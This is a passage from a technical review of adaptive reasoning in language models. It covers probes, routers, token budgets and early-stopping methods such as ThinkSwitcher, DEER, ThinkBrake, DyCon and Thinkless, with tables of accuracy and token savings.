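A system could instead let the model start reasoning and decide soon afterwards whether it should continue. Boppana and colleagues used probes to predict a model's final answer. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) looked for a signal of whether the answer would be correct. The study used 1,500 problems from the MATH dataset, half from difficulty levels 1 and 2 and half from levels 4 and 5.

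A probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. The best simple baseline, which combined the length so far with the model's uncertainty about the next token, reached 0.59.

Much of the 0.84 comes from telling easy problems from hard ones. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor that knew only which half a problem came from would already score about 0.77. The results within each half are more informative:

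| Reasoning tokens so far | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Four tokens are too few to make real progress on a problem, so the first row mostly reflects the question. The next 28 tokens improve the prediction modestly and take almost no compute to generate.

David also stopped every response at 512 tokens. Qwen3-8B normally writes thousands of tokens on such problems, and 566 of the 1,500 traces were unfinished at the limit, close to the 621 or so that it got wrong. The probe may have learned which problems would take more than 512 tokens. That would be useful for setting a budget, but not for distinguishing problems the model can solve from problems it can't.

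### Choosing before reasoning starts

Tan, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Zero-Step Thinking* that deciding whether to reason at all is a harder version of deciding when to stop. Both decisions rely on a test of whether the model is ready to answer, based on the question and the reasoning so far. A system that decides when to stop can repeat the test as the reasoning grows, but one that chooses a mode at the start applies it only once, when the reasoning is just an empty block or a stock sentence saying that thinking is finished. That text is the same for every question, so it contains no information about the one being asked.

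They took six methods designed for early stopping, added one that asks the model directly whether it needs to reason, and used them to choose a mode at the start. The models were three versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. These are some results for the 7-billion-parameter version:

| Method | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | GPQA-Diamond accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always think | 93.0% | 4,100 | 47.5% | 8,447 |
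| Never think | 78.0% | 781 | 19.2% | 688 |
| Model states its confidence | 82.6% | 1,776 | 29.3% | 4,093 |
| Model asked whether to reason | 90.0% | 3,381 | 38.9% | 6,925 |
| Probability of a trial answer | 93.2% | 3,912 | 47.0% | 8,269 |
| Entropy of a trial answer | 92.6% | 3,871 | 48.0% | 6,693 |

Relying on the model's stated confidence saved more than half the tokens but lowered accuracy by 10 points on MATH-500 and 18 on GPQA-Diamond. The last two methods have the model produce a trial answer and measure how strongly it favors that answer. They kept accuracy almost unchanged, but mostly because they let the model think on nearly every question, so they saved few tokens.

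Even these results are optimistic, because Tan and colleagues chose the thresholds for the internal methods by hand after seeing how each performed. When they varied the thresholds on the 7-billion-parameter model, the best method sometimes did worse than picking a mode at random. The experiments tested only choices made at the start, so the claim that stopping later is easier rests on the argument about information and on other groups' results.

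The thinking and "no thinking" modes of the 32-billion-parameter model differed little in practice. The "no thinking" mode used slightly more tokens than thinking on MATH-500 and 25% more on AIME 2025, apparently because the model restarted its reasoning in the visible answer.

### Matching length to difficulty

Reasoning models already vary the length of their traces on their own. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) examined how well trace length follows difficulty in two 1.5-billion-parameter models, R1-Distill and R1-Preview. They sampled ten answers to each question from each model, and classed a question as easy for a model if all ten answers were right and hard if all ten were wrong.

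To find differences within these groups, they compared the models with each other. A question that both models always solve is probably easier than one that only one of them always solves. On MATH, R1-Preview averaged 1,691 tokens on questions that both models always solved and 2,833 on those that only it always solved. R1-Distill showed a similar increase, so both models wrote more on the harder of the questions they always solved.

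The pattern did not hold on hard questions. R1-Preview wrote less on MATH questions that both models always failed (5,846 tokens) than on those that only R1-Distill always failed (6,646). R1-Distill, however, wrote more on the questions that both always failed than on those that only R1-Preview always failed. Su and colleagues conclude that models often fail to detect that a very hard problem needs more reasoning, which they call underthinking.

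By the decision rule, though, a model should write less on a problem it could not solve even with more reasoning. Writing less is a mistake only if more reasoning would have solved the problem, which the study did not test. The sampled answers were also limited to about 8,000 tokens. The average lengths were so close to this limit that it must have cut off many traces. This would cause solvable questions to be classed as "hard" and hide how long the models would have continued.

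*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found a more regular pattern across a wider range of models, with longer traces on questions that models got wrong more often. Lugoloobi and colleagues add that trace length may depend on how hard humans find a problem. GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on competition problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably. Probes on its activations also predicted the students' difficulty ratings (a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.84) far better than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.58).

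### Newer models

Studies from 2026 offer little evidence that newer models are good at judging when reasoning is worthwhile. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including two versions of DeepSeek-V4, exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions with one token budget for the whole exam. The models could see every question and its point value at the start and work in any order.

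The models mostly worked in the order of the exam and used the most tokens on the early questions. Point values, which correspond to V in the decision rule, had almost no effect. Harder questions did get more tokens, but the correlation between difficulty and tokens fell from 0.33 in exams of 5 questions to 0.11 in exams of 20, where the choice mattered most. Fan and colleagues infer that a model keeps working on a hard question once it has started, without having decided beforehand that the question deserves the effort.

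In one version of the exam, 32% of the reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model also got wrong when it received them individually, with up to 40,960 tokens. The model had only one attempt at each question in that check, so it might have been able to solve some of them. Every model scored lower on the 20-question exams than when it received the questions separately with equal shares of the budget. The average difference was 5.0 points, some of which may have arisen because having 20 questions in one prompt distracted the models.

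In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Dipta (2026) asked models to plan how they would handle a set of problems before solving any of them. Each model was given about 30 problems and a budget of half the tokens it had previously used to answer them all. It had to choose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to give each. A score of 0 means the plan did no better than a random order, and 1 means it matched an oracle plan based on which problems the model could solve and how many tokens each would take.

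Across 20 models in 30 configurations, the average score was 0.10 when the token allocations were only advisory and −0.60 when they were binding, meaning that a problem received no credit if the model's earlier answer had used more tokens than allocated. The binding score is somewhat harsh, because the random baseline did not have to commit to allocations and a model might write less if it knew its limit. Still, giving each chosen problem an equal share of the budget recovered 57% of the difference, so the models' own estimates were worse than an equal split.

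Models that solved more problems did not consistently plan better. Reasoning before planning did help them spot problems with no answer. In ten models tested with and without it, the share of these problems they left out rose from 26% to 47%. This improvement requires reasoning first and applies to only one kind of problem that models can't solve.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model predicts its own success on very hard problems. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then tried to settle them. For the 87 that were valid and still open, its average estimated chance of success was 61.7%, but it settled nine (10.3%).

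Its ranking was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.71, though nine successes are too few to measure this precisely. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A system dividing a fixed budget among questions could use such a ranking as it is. A system that applies the decision rule to each question separately needs accurate probabilities, so it would first have to correct them against the model's past results.

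## Routing, token budgets and early stopping

People who run a model can limit its reasoning without retraining it in three ways. Routing decides whether the model should reason about a question before it starts. A token budget caps the length of the reasoning in advance. Early stopping monitors the reasoning and ends it once some signal suggests that the answer is ready. Oracle versions of all three save many tokens, and an early-stopping oracle also raises accuracy by several points. Practical methods so far save fewer tokens and often lower accuracy slightly.

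### The cost of routing mistakes

Suppose a system receives 100 questions, 80 easy and 20 hard. The model gets 95% of the easy questions right when it answers directly and 92% when it reasons. It gets 30% of the hard questions right when it answers directly and 70% when it reasons. The table shows the expected number of correct answers.

| Policy | Easy (80) | Hard (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
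| Always answer directly | 76.0 | 6.0 | 82.0 |
| Always reason | 73.6 | 14.0 | 87.6 |
| Perfect routing | 76.0 | 14.0 | 90.0 |
| Router that is wrong on 10% of each kind | 75.8 | 13.2 | 89.0 |

Reasoning about an easy question by mistake reduces the expected number of correct answers by 0.03, while answering a hard question directly by mistake reduces it by 0.40, about 13 times as much. If the router makes mistakes at the same rate e on both kinds, its score is 90 − 10.4e. When e is about 23%, this falls to 87.6, the score from always reasoning, and with more errors the router is less accurate than always reasoning. Even at that error rate, the router would save a lot of tokens because it uses reasoning on only about 34 of the 100 questions.

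A router should therefore choose reasoning when a question's difficulty is unclear. A router that sends 25% of the easy questions to reasoning but misses only 5% of the hard ones also scores 89.0, although it makes 21 routing mistakes instead of 10. However, it uses reasoning on 39 questions instead of 26.

Perfect routing beats constant reasoning here only because reasoning lowers accuracy on the easy questions. If the model got 95% of them right with or without reasoning, constant reasoning would also score 90.0. Routing could then save tokens but not improve accuracy, and every hard question it failed to send to reasoning would lower the score.

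### A router that predicts both modes

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkSwitcher*, built a router that chooses between long and short reasoning. They sampled answers to each training question in both modes, usually eight per mode, and recorded the share that were correct. A small network then learned to predict the two success rates from the model's internal representation of the question. A new question gets long reasoning if

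predicted success with long reasoning − predicted success with short reasoning ≥ τ

Under this rule, a model should reason only when the benefit justifies the resources used. The threshold τ represents those resources relative to the value of a correct answer. For a model with 7 billion parameters, τ was 5 percentage points.

Because errors in either prediction affect the estimated benefit, Liang and colleagues also penalized the network during training for errors in the predicted difference. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and token use, but doubling the penalty's weight removed the improvement.

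As in Qwen3's "no-think" mode, the model still writes some steps in its visible answer when it uses the short mode, so ThinkSwitcher does not test direct answering. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's averages over seven mathematics test sets:

| Policy | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always short | 46.0% | 1,079 |
| Always long | 64.6% | 7,617 |
| Random choice, long 75% of the time | 58.9% | 5,918 |
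| ThinkSwitcher | 62.8% | 5,405 |

ThinkSwitcher used 29% fewer tokens and lost 1.8 points of accuracy. A random mix of the two modes with the same number of tokens would score about 58.3%, so ThinkSwitcher's predictions added about 4.5 points. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models used 33% and 21% fewer tokens, respectively, and lost similar amounts of accuracy.

The router saved proportionally more tokens on hard problems than on easy ones. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it cut token use by 38% on AIME 2025 and by 17% on GSM8K, a set of grade school problems. Short reasoning is less accurate than long reasoning even on GSM8K (87.5% against 93.0%), so the long mode was often justified there. On AIME, the model fails many questions in either mode, and a router that predicts this will skip the long reasoning. This is sensible under the decision rule, but people usually expect savings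 to come from less overthinking on easy problems.

A simpler approach is to let the model do the routing itself. One method in *HRBench* (2026), a benchmark for switching between thinking modes, has a model label each problem as needing full thinking, no thinking or a budget of 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. But models tend to choose reasoning when asked. In *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), a model could decide whether to reason before judging which of two AI responses was better. It chose reasoning for nearly every pair, so it used about as much compute as reasoning every time. A trained router achieved a better balance of accuracy and compute.

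### Dividing a budget between questions

The simplest routers either let the model reason about a question without a token limit or have it answer without reasoning. Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026), in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead divided a fixed number of tokens among a batch of questions.

Researchers measured how quickly a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, solves GSM8K problems. For each problem, they generated 100 reasoning traces and forced an answer after every 16 tokens, up to 256. They plotted the share of correct answers at each point as a curve of accuracy against token budget, then trained a small network to predict this curve from the model's activations on the question alone. Activations from the middle layers worked best, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the measured values.

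The scheduler gives every question 16 tokens. It then gives 16 more to whichever question has the largest predicted gain, and repeats this until the budget runs out.

The procedure can miss a gain that comes later. Suppose there are 80 tokens for two questions with these predicted chances of success, and question A improves no further after 48 tokens:

| Tokens | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
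| 16 | 10% | 5% |
| 32 | 60% | 10% |
| 48 | 66% | 40% |

After each question gets its first 16 tokens, question A gets the next two portions, because they add 50 and 6 percentage points while B's next portion would add only 5. B gets the last portion. The expected number of correct answers is 0.66 + 0.10, or 0.76. Giving A 32 tokens and B 48 would have raised it to 1.00.

Brown and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to label each question easy, medium or hard, then gave all questions with the same label the same budget. At every budget they tested, this did better than predicting a separate curve for each question. They suggest that broad categories are less sensitive to prediction errors.

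At best, predictive scheduling raised accuracy by 7.9 points over equal budgets with the same total tokens, which closed more than half the gap to an oracle given the true curves. But the version that predicted separate curves beat equal budgets only when the average budget was below about 96 to 128 tokens. Above that, it did worse, because most questions already had enough tokens under an equal split and wrong predictions could lower accuracy more than correct ones could raise it.

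These budgets are very small. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 2,335 tokens on GSM8K when Liang and colleagues let it reason freely, about nine times the largest budget in this experiment. The difficulty labels were not very accurate. The fine-tuned model got 66.3% of them right, but labeling every question "medium" would have got 58.7% right. OpenAI's o4-mini, given three examples, got only 41.6%.

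When tokens were scarce, the oracle gave most of them to easy questions, and it shifted them to medium and then hard questions only as the budget grew. A few dozen tokens can be enough to solve an easy question, while a hard one may gain nothing until it has had hundreds. The common advice to reason more on harder problems therefore depends on having enough tokens to solve them.

### Stopping when a trial answer looks certain

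Early stopping can use evidence that does not exist before the reasoning starts. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, look for that evidence when the model is about to change direction, which it often signals with a word such as "Wait". Their method, called DEER, works as follows:

1. When the model writes such a word, DEER replaces it with a prompt for the final answer.
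2. The model writes a trial answer.
3. DEER takes the probability of the most likely token at each position in the answer and averages these probabilities.
4. If the average is above a threshold, DEER ends the reasoning. Otherwise it deletes the trial answer and lets the model continue from where it was.

Averaging a model's confidence across tokens can hide doubt about the part of an answer that matters. If a five-token answer has four tokens at 99% and one crucial digit at 60%, the average is still 91%. A model can also be confident in a wrong answer.

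In the first version of the paper, DEER shortened the output of four DeepSeek models by 30 to 43% and raised their average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Part of the accuracy gain may come from a poor baseline. Without DEER, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 26.7% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,787 tokens. In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) got 50.0% from the same model with 13,008 tokens. The smallest model's baseline on GPQA-Diamond was 5.6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Both figures suggest that many baseline traces hit a length limit before reaching an answer, in which case some of the gain would come from DEER stopping the model early enough to give any answer at all.

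The 2026 conference version of *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (DEER) covers 11 models and 10 benchmarks, and reports 19.1 to 80.1% shorter reasoning with 0.3 to 5.0% higher accuracy. Other groups got worse results. In Tu and colleagues' tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, DEER cut tokens by 24 to 52%, but accuracy fell on four of six test sets and did not rise on any. In *ThinkBrake*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) found that DEER lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average accuracy from 83.7% to 79.0%. Both groups were comparing DEER with their own methods, so they had less reason to make it perform as well as possible.

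### Stopping when the model is nearly ready to stop

ThinkBrake, the method that Song and colleagues developed, needs no trial answers. At the end of each sentence, it compares the probability of the most likely next token with the probability of the marker that ends the thinking. It stops the reasoning when

log(p_continue / p_stop) ≤ τ

For most models they set τ to 0.1, so the model stops when the end marker is at least about 90% as likely as the best alternative. If the best alternative has a probability of 40%, the model stops if the marker's probability is at least about 36%. With greedy decoding, where the model always writes the most likely token, this amounts to giving the marker a fixed bonus at the end of every sentence.

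A stopping rule based on the ratio of the top token's probability to the end marker's scored 62 to 67% on AIME, while a version based on the difference scored only about 30 to 35%. When a model is uncertain how to continue, it spreads its probability over many tokens. The top token might have 3% and the end marker 0.1%, a difference of under 3 points even though the top token is 30 times as likely. A rule based on the difference can therefore stop the model when it is most uncertain.

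These are the averages over six benchmarks in mathematics and science:

| Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, ThinkBrake | Thinking tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 83.7% | 79.7% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3% | 77.4% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.7% | 82.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 64.9% | 63.2% | 30.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 72.8% | 72.7% | 13.5% |

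Four models saved 8 to 19% of their tokens with almost no change in accuracy. The two that saved the most also lost the most accuracy. Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost accuracy almost entirely on the harder benchmarks. Its accuracy fell by 9.9 points on AIME 2024 and 13.4 on AIME 2025, but by only 0.3 on GSM8K, and rose by 1.3 on MATH-500.

ThinkBrake must have stopped too early on some AIME questions. Letting the model finish gave much higher accuracy, so continuing past ThinkBrake's stopping points must have corrected more answers than it spoiled. Song and colleagues argue that ThinkBrake did not stop too early, because it used more tokens on average than an oracle that stopped at the best point in hindsight. They instead blame flawed reasoning that came after the model had solved the problem but before ThinkBrake stopped it. Their argument is unconvincing because a method can stop later than the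 oracle on average and still stop too soon on some questions. Caldarella and colleagues saw a similar problem when they stopped traces as soon as the answer had settled.

ThinkBrake still falls well short of the oracle. On the four mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged about 86% accuracy with full reasoning. The oracle raised this to 94% with 54% fewer thinking tokens, while ThinkBrake lowered it to 80% with about 27% fewer.

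ThinkBrake also requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial providers hide. *Entropy After ‹/Think›* (2025) avoids this problem by using a small open model to read the reasoning and supply the stopping signal. The method worked with a 4-billion-parameter model monitoring Claude 3.7. On models whose token probabilities were available, it saved 12 to 22% of tokens on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 without lowering accuracy.

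The savings can be much larger on questions that need little reasoning. Boppana and colleagues stopped a model once a probe of its activations reached 95% confidence in an answer. On MMLU, where the answer is often available from the start, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original performance.

### Updating the estimate of difficulty

DyCon, from Tu and colleagues, repeatedly estimates how much reasoning is left and steers the model toward or away from further checking. They recorded a model's reasoning on 600 training problems and noted, at each paragraph break, how many tokens r remained before the thinking ended. They converted this into a difficulty score between 0 and 1:

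d = (ln(1 + r) − m) / (M − m)

where m and M are the smallest and largest values of ln(1 + r) in the data. The logarithm keeps a few very long traces from dominating. If r ranged from 0 to 20,000, then 100 remaining tokens would give a score of 0.47 and 1,000 would give 0.70. A linear formula then learned to predict d from the model's activations at each break.

While the model works on a new problem, DyCon updates the predicted difficulty at every break, so a problem that seemed hard at first can be rated easy once the model has found the key step. When the predicted difficulty is low, DyCon makes words that introduce more checking, such as "wait", less likely, and when it is high, DyCon leaves the model freer to use them.

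With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DyCon saved tokens on all six mathematics test sets and did not lower accuracy on any:

| Test set | Accuracy, before and after | Tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.6%, 91.1% | 1,214, 880 |
| MMLU algebra | 90.0%, 91.0% | 2,387, 1,488 |
| MATH-500 | 92.0%, 92.0% | 3,955, 3,216 |
| AMC 2023 | 87.5%, 90.0% | 6,193, 3,801 |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0%, 53.3% | 13,008, 10,906 |
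| AIME 2025 | 36.7%, 36.7% | 15,245, 12,415 |

The gains on AMC and AIME 2024 each equal one extra problem, so the better reading is that accuracy stayed about the same.

DyCon's weakness is that it defines difficulty by how many tokens a model will still write, which can be more than it needs. If a model habitually writes 1,000 tokens rechecking a finished sum, the fitted formula rates that stage as fairly difficult. DyCon may therefore leave some of the most regular waste in place, which could be one reason its savings are moderate.

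### The best that each policy could do

Guan and colleagues compared the limits of the three policies using the traces from their overthinking study. They already had an estimate of accuracy at every stopping point in every trace, so they could calculate the best choices an oracle could make under each policy for any total number of tokens. The routing oracle gives each question either no reasoning or full reasoning. The budget oracle gives each question its own token cap, which applies to all 16 of its traces. The early-stopping oracle picks a stopping point for each trace separately.

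Full reasoning scores 72.3% on average over their six models and four benchmarks.

| Oracle | Share of tokens needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy | Share of tokens at highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 71.4% | about 73% | 94.2% |
| Budget per question | 35.0% | about 76% | 87.2% |
| Early stopping | 14.2% | about 81% | 58.6% |

The order follows from the options each oracle has, because adding options can never make the best choice worse. A budget of zero gives the same result as routing a question to no reasoning, and a very large budget gives the same result as full reasoning. The budget oracle can therefore match anything the routing oracle does, and can also choose any budget in between. The early-stopping oracle can likewise match any shared cap by stopping each trace at that length.

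Suppose a model always solves a problem after 1,000 tokens but writes 8,000 if nothing stops it. Routing either uses all 8,000 tokens or loses the answer, while a budget of 1,000 is enough to get it.

Stopping each trace separately helps when traces for the same question have the right answer at different times. Suppose one trace has the right answer from token 500 to token 2,000 and then abandons it, and another finds it only at token 3,000. No shared token cap would get the right answer from both. Guan and colleagues found that for two traces by the same model on the same question, the share of tokens after the best stopping point differed by 20 percentage points on average.

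The early-stopping figures are probably too optimistic. The 81% ceiling is full reasoning's 72.3% plus the 9.03-point loss that Guan and colleagues measured between the best point and the end of each trace, so noise and hindsight inflate it too. Noise inflates the other two oracles' results less, because they choose using 256 answers from all 16 traces rather than 16 answers from one trace. Some of early stopping's advantage over budgets must come from this difference.

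Guan and colleagues also built OTBench, a benchmark that scores methods against these limits. It already records the accuracy at each stopping point, so testing a new method requires only the points where it would stop. They adapted ThinkSwitcher, Predictive Scheduling and ThinkBrake to it, and all three fell below the limits for their type of policy. The adaptations may account for some of the shortfall. For example, they trained the budget predictor on the average length at which each trace was most accurate, which is not the oracle's budget. On the other hand, OTBench counts only reasoning tokens and leaves out the computation needed to produce the stopping signal.

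In practice, a method with more freedom can also go wrong in more ways. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) compared learned early stopping with the simplest budget, a single cap for every question. Both methods had to limit how often they lost an answer that full reasoning would have got right. With that limit set at 5% of questions, learned stopping saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more tokens than the single cap on free-form mathematics with Qwen3 models, but its accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points lower than that of full reasoning. It had no such advantage over the cap on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

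Neither method was always better across four models and five benchmarks, and which one did better could depend on the error limit or on how much computation it took to check a provisional answer. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend testing both on a sample of the questions the system will receive. When they set up a policy on one task and used it on another, it exceeded the error limit in 18 of 44 cases, and setting it up again on the new task fixed this.

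### Easier and more varied questions

On Guan and colleagues' benchmarks, perfect routing between direct answering and full reasoning saves 28.6% of the tokens at equal accuracy but cannot raise accuracy by even one point. Direct answering must therefore rarely beat full reasoning on these questions. Most of the harm they measured came from reasoning for too long, and skipping reasoning would not have avoided it.

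This depends heavily on the choice of questions. Even on MATH-500, the easiest of the four benchmarks, the models did much worse without reasoning, so a router can safely send few questions to direct answering.

Suppose instead that 90% of a system's questions are easy enough to answer directly with no loss of accuracy, and that the other 10% resemble these benchmarks and take five times as much reasoning per question. A perfect router would then match the accuracy of full reasoning with about 26% of the tokens instead of 71%. It would still not improve accuracy much unless reasoning caused errors on the easy questions, as in the example of 100 questions.

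*Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) is the closest 2026 test of a varied mix. Its router chooses among five options drawn from three models, two of which it can run at different effort settings. A small model reads the question without writing anything, and simple formulas use its activations to predict each option's chance of success and output length. The router then picks the option with the best expected value after costs.

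Predicting length reduced costs. On LiveCodeBench, the router reached 90% of the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of its options, at 49% of the cost of using that model for every question. A router that assumed a typical length for each option needed 69%. On a mixture of the study's nine benchmarks, predicting the length for each question saved 22.4% compared with using the typical length for its benchmark, so the savings didn't come only from recognizing the type of question.

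Milios and Pal also ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking on and off. Thinking raised accuracy by 2.8 to 22.1 points, depending on the dataset, and made the output 11 to 33 times as long. Where the gain is only 2.8 points, thinking probably makes no difference on most questions, and a good router could avoid much of the extra output. But all nine benchmarks consist of mathematics, programming, reasoning or academic questions. Ordinary users also ask models to rewrite emails or look up simple facts, and these benchmarks don't measure how often a router would make mistakes on such requests.

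Larger evaluations of routing between models suggest that mistakes would be common. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared 10 routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models. Most performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. According to the benchmark averages listed in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best single model scored 68.0%, the best router 71.9%, and an oracle that could pick any model with a correct answer 91.6%. The oracle's score is partly luck, since one of the 33 models will often guess right. An oracle that picks the best model for each dataset is a fairer comparison, and it scored 73.1%, only slightly more than the best router.

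*The Routing Plateau* (2026) found a similar limit in 21 routing methods. The routers learned which models were good in general but could not predict which would succeed on a particular hard question. More training data, larger networks and more thorough training raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. The paper suggests that routers may need part of an attempt as input before choosing a model, which would make routing similar to early stopping.

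## Adaptive reasoning in trained models and commercial products

A router is separate from the model, so it can only estimate what the model can do without reasoning. Developers can instead train the model itself to choose whether to reason, by rewarding it for short answers when they are correct. Research models have worked this way since 2025, and some commercial models now decide for each request whether to reason.

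### Two control tokens and a reward

In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to begin every response with one of two control tokens. One token leads to a short answer, which still includes some working, and the other leads to a long chain of reasoning.

In the first stage, Fang and colleagues trained the model to write both long and short responses. For each question, they collected a long response from DeepSeek-R1 and a short one from a small mathematics chat model, put the matching token in front of each, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs.

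The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight responses to each question, choosing a token each time, and received these rewards:

- 1 for a correct short answer
- 1 − γ for a correct long answer, where γ is between 0 and 1
- −1 for a wrong answer of either kind

If p_S and p_L are the model's chances of being right in the short and long modes, the expected rewards are 2p_S − 1 and (2 − γ)p_L − 1. The long mode therefore pays when

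p_L − p_S > γp_L / 2

With γ = 0.2 and p_L = 90%, the reward favors the long mode only if reasoning raises accuracy by more than 9 percentage points. When p_L is 2%, the threshold is only 0.2 points, so even a rise from 1% to 2% is enough. The reward doesn't penalize length when the answer is wrong, so it gives the model little incentive to give up on questions beyond its ability.

The standard training method, GRPO, makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average for its group. It spreads the update evenly over the response's tokens, so a control token followed by T other tokens gets a weight of 1/(T + 1). That is about 1/500 in a 500-token answer and 1/5,000 in a 5,000-token one. The model therefore learned about the short mode much faster than the long one, and within 120 training steps, fewer than 10 of the 1,024 responses in each step were long.

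Fang and colleagues prevented the collapse by training the choice of mode and the quality of the answer separately:

α × (update for the control token) + (1/T) × (sum of the updates for the other T tokens)

They set α to 1/1,000, roughly the weight the control token would have had in a 1,000-token response. With this fixed weight, the choice of mode counts equally in short and long responses. When they tried a weight of 0.5, the model sent questions to the long mode before its short answers had time to improve.

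| Test set | Original model | Thinkless | Long mode used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.5%, 1,919 tokens | 84.2%, 624 tokens | 13% |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8%, 3,029 tokens | 94.6%, 1,144 tokens | 26% |
| MATH-500 | 86.1%, 5,675 tokens | 81.8%, 2,555 tokens | 52% |
| AIME 2024 | 28.0%, 18,063 tokens | 27.3%, 7,099 tokens | 100% |

Thinkless cut token use on GSM8K by two thirds without losing accuracy, but it lost 4.2 points on MATH-500. Much of that loss may come from the first training stage, which lowered the long mode's accuracy by 2.5 to 3.3 points, depending on the training data.

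On AIME, the model used the long mode for every problem, even though it failed most of them. It still saved 61% of the tokens, which can't have come from choosing the short mode. Reinforcement learning had also shortened the long responses, so only part of the savings on other benchmarks comes from adaptive choice.

A separate 7-billion-parameter router scored only 16.7% on AIME, much worse than Thinkless, because it sent only 47% of the problems to the reasoning model. It did slightly better than Thinkless on GSM8K, scoring 85.9% with 563 tokens. The small chat model it used for easy questions scored 85.7% on GSM8K alone with 447 tokens, so almost any policy that avoided long reasoning would have worked on those problems.

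### Other ways to train the choice

*Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) applies a similar two-stage method to everyday requests as well as mathematics. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each question twice with thinking and twice without, so neither mode can disappear from the training data. A program or a reward model scores the answers. The better mode receives a reward, but thinking counts as better only if its score is higher by a margin of 0.2. This reward affects only the token that selects the mode, while a second reward goes to the best answer within each mode.

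For the 7-billion-parameter model, this second stage raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to 66.7% and on MBPP from 70.6% to 81.5%. Accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed, at 93.8%, but the model thought less often on that benchmark's easier problems. The main results give accuracy but not token counts, so they do not show how much computation the model saved.

The reported results include "hybrid accuracy", the share of MATH-500 questions on which the model correctly chooses whether to think before answering. The correct choice is the mode that scores better or, when the scores are nearly tied, the one that gives the shorter response. Hybrid accuracy rose from 34.2% in the earlier model to 71.9%. The earlier model thought on most questions at every difficulty level, so its low score suggests that not thinking was usually the correct choice. A model that never thought might have scored in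 the 60s, which makes 71.9% less impressive. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reached only 54.4%, and it came to think more often during training, while the larger model came to think less.

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, kept a single mode and penalized length. They estimated the difficulty of each training question from how much another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote when answering it, and added a little if its answer was wrong. A correct answer earns 1 − λ and a wrong one −0.2 − λ, where

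λ = min(0.5, length / 9,000) × (difficulty + 0.8)

and difficulty runs from 0.2 to 1.8. Unlike Thinkless, this method also penalizes long wrong answers.

The aim was to shorten reasoning on simple questions and preserve it on hard ones, but the formula as printed does the opposite. A 900-token answer loses 0.10 on the easiest questions and 0.26 on the hardest. Even so, the trained model saved proportionally more on easier test sets. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

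| Test set | Before | After | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6%, 1,097 tokens | 94.3%, 363 tokens | 67% |
| MATH-500 | 87.8%, 3,187 tokens | 92.2%, 1,355 tokens | 57% |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7%, 7,442 tokens | 43.3%, 5,950 tokens | 20% |

The simplest explanation is that traces on easy problems contain more redundant text, so any pressure to be brief shortens them more. The GSM8K result also suggests that the extra reasoning was wasteful rather than harmful, since cutting two thirds of the reasoning did not raise accuracy.

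The large gain on AIME probably comes from a limit of about 8,000 tokens on every run. The original model averaged 7,442 tokens, so many of its traces must have hit the limit before reaching an answer. Shorter reasoning helps a model finish within the limit, but the result doesn't show that the model with shorter reasoning would beat the original if the original had enough tokens to finish.

Prompting alone achieved much of the token saving on Qwen3-4B. When prompted to keep each step to a brief draft, the model scored 94.2% on GSM8K with 464 tokens, without the additional training. But the same prompt made DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B write more, raising its average from 1,726 tokens to 2,123, while training cut it to 495.

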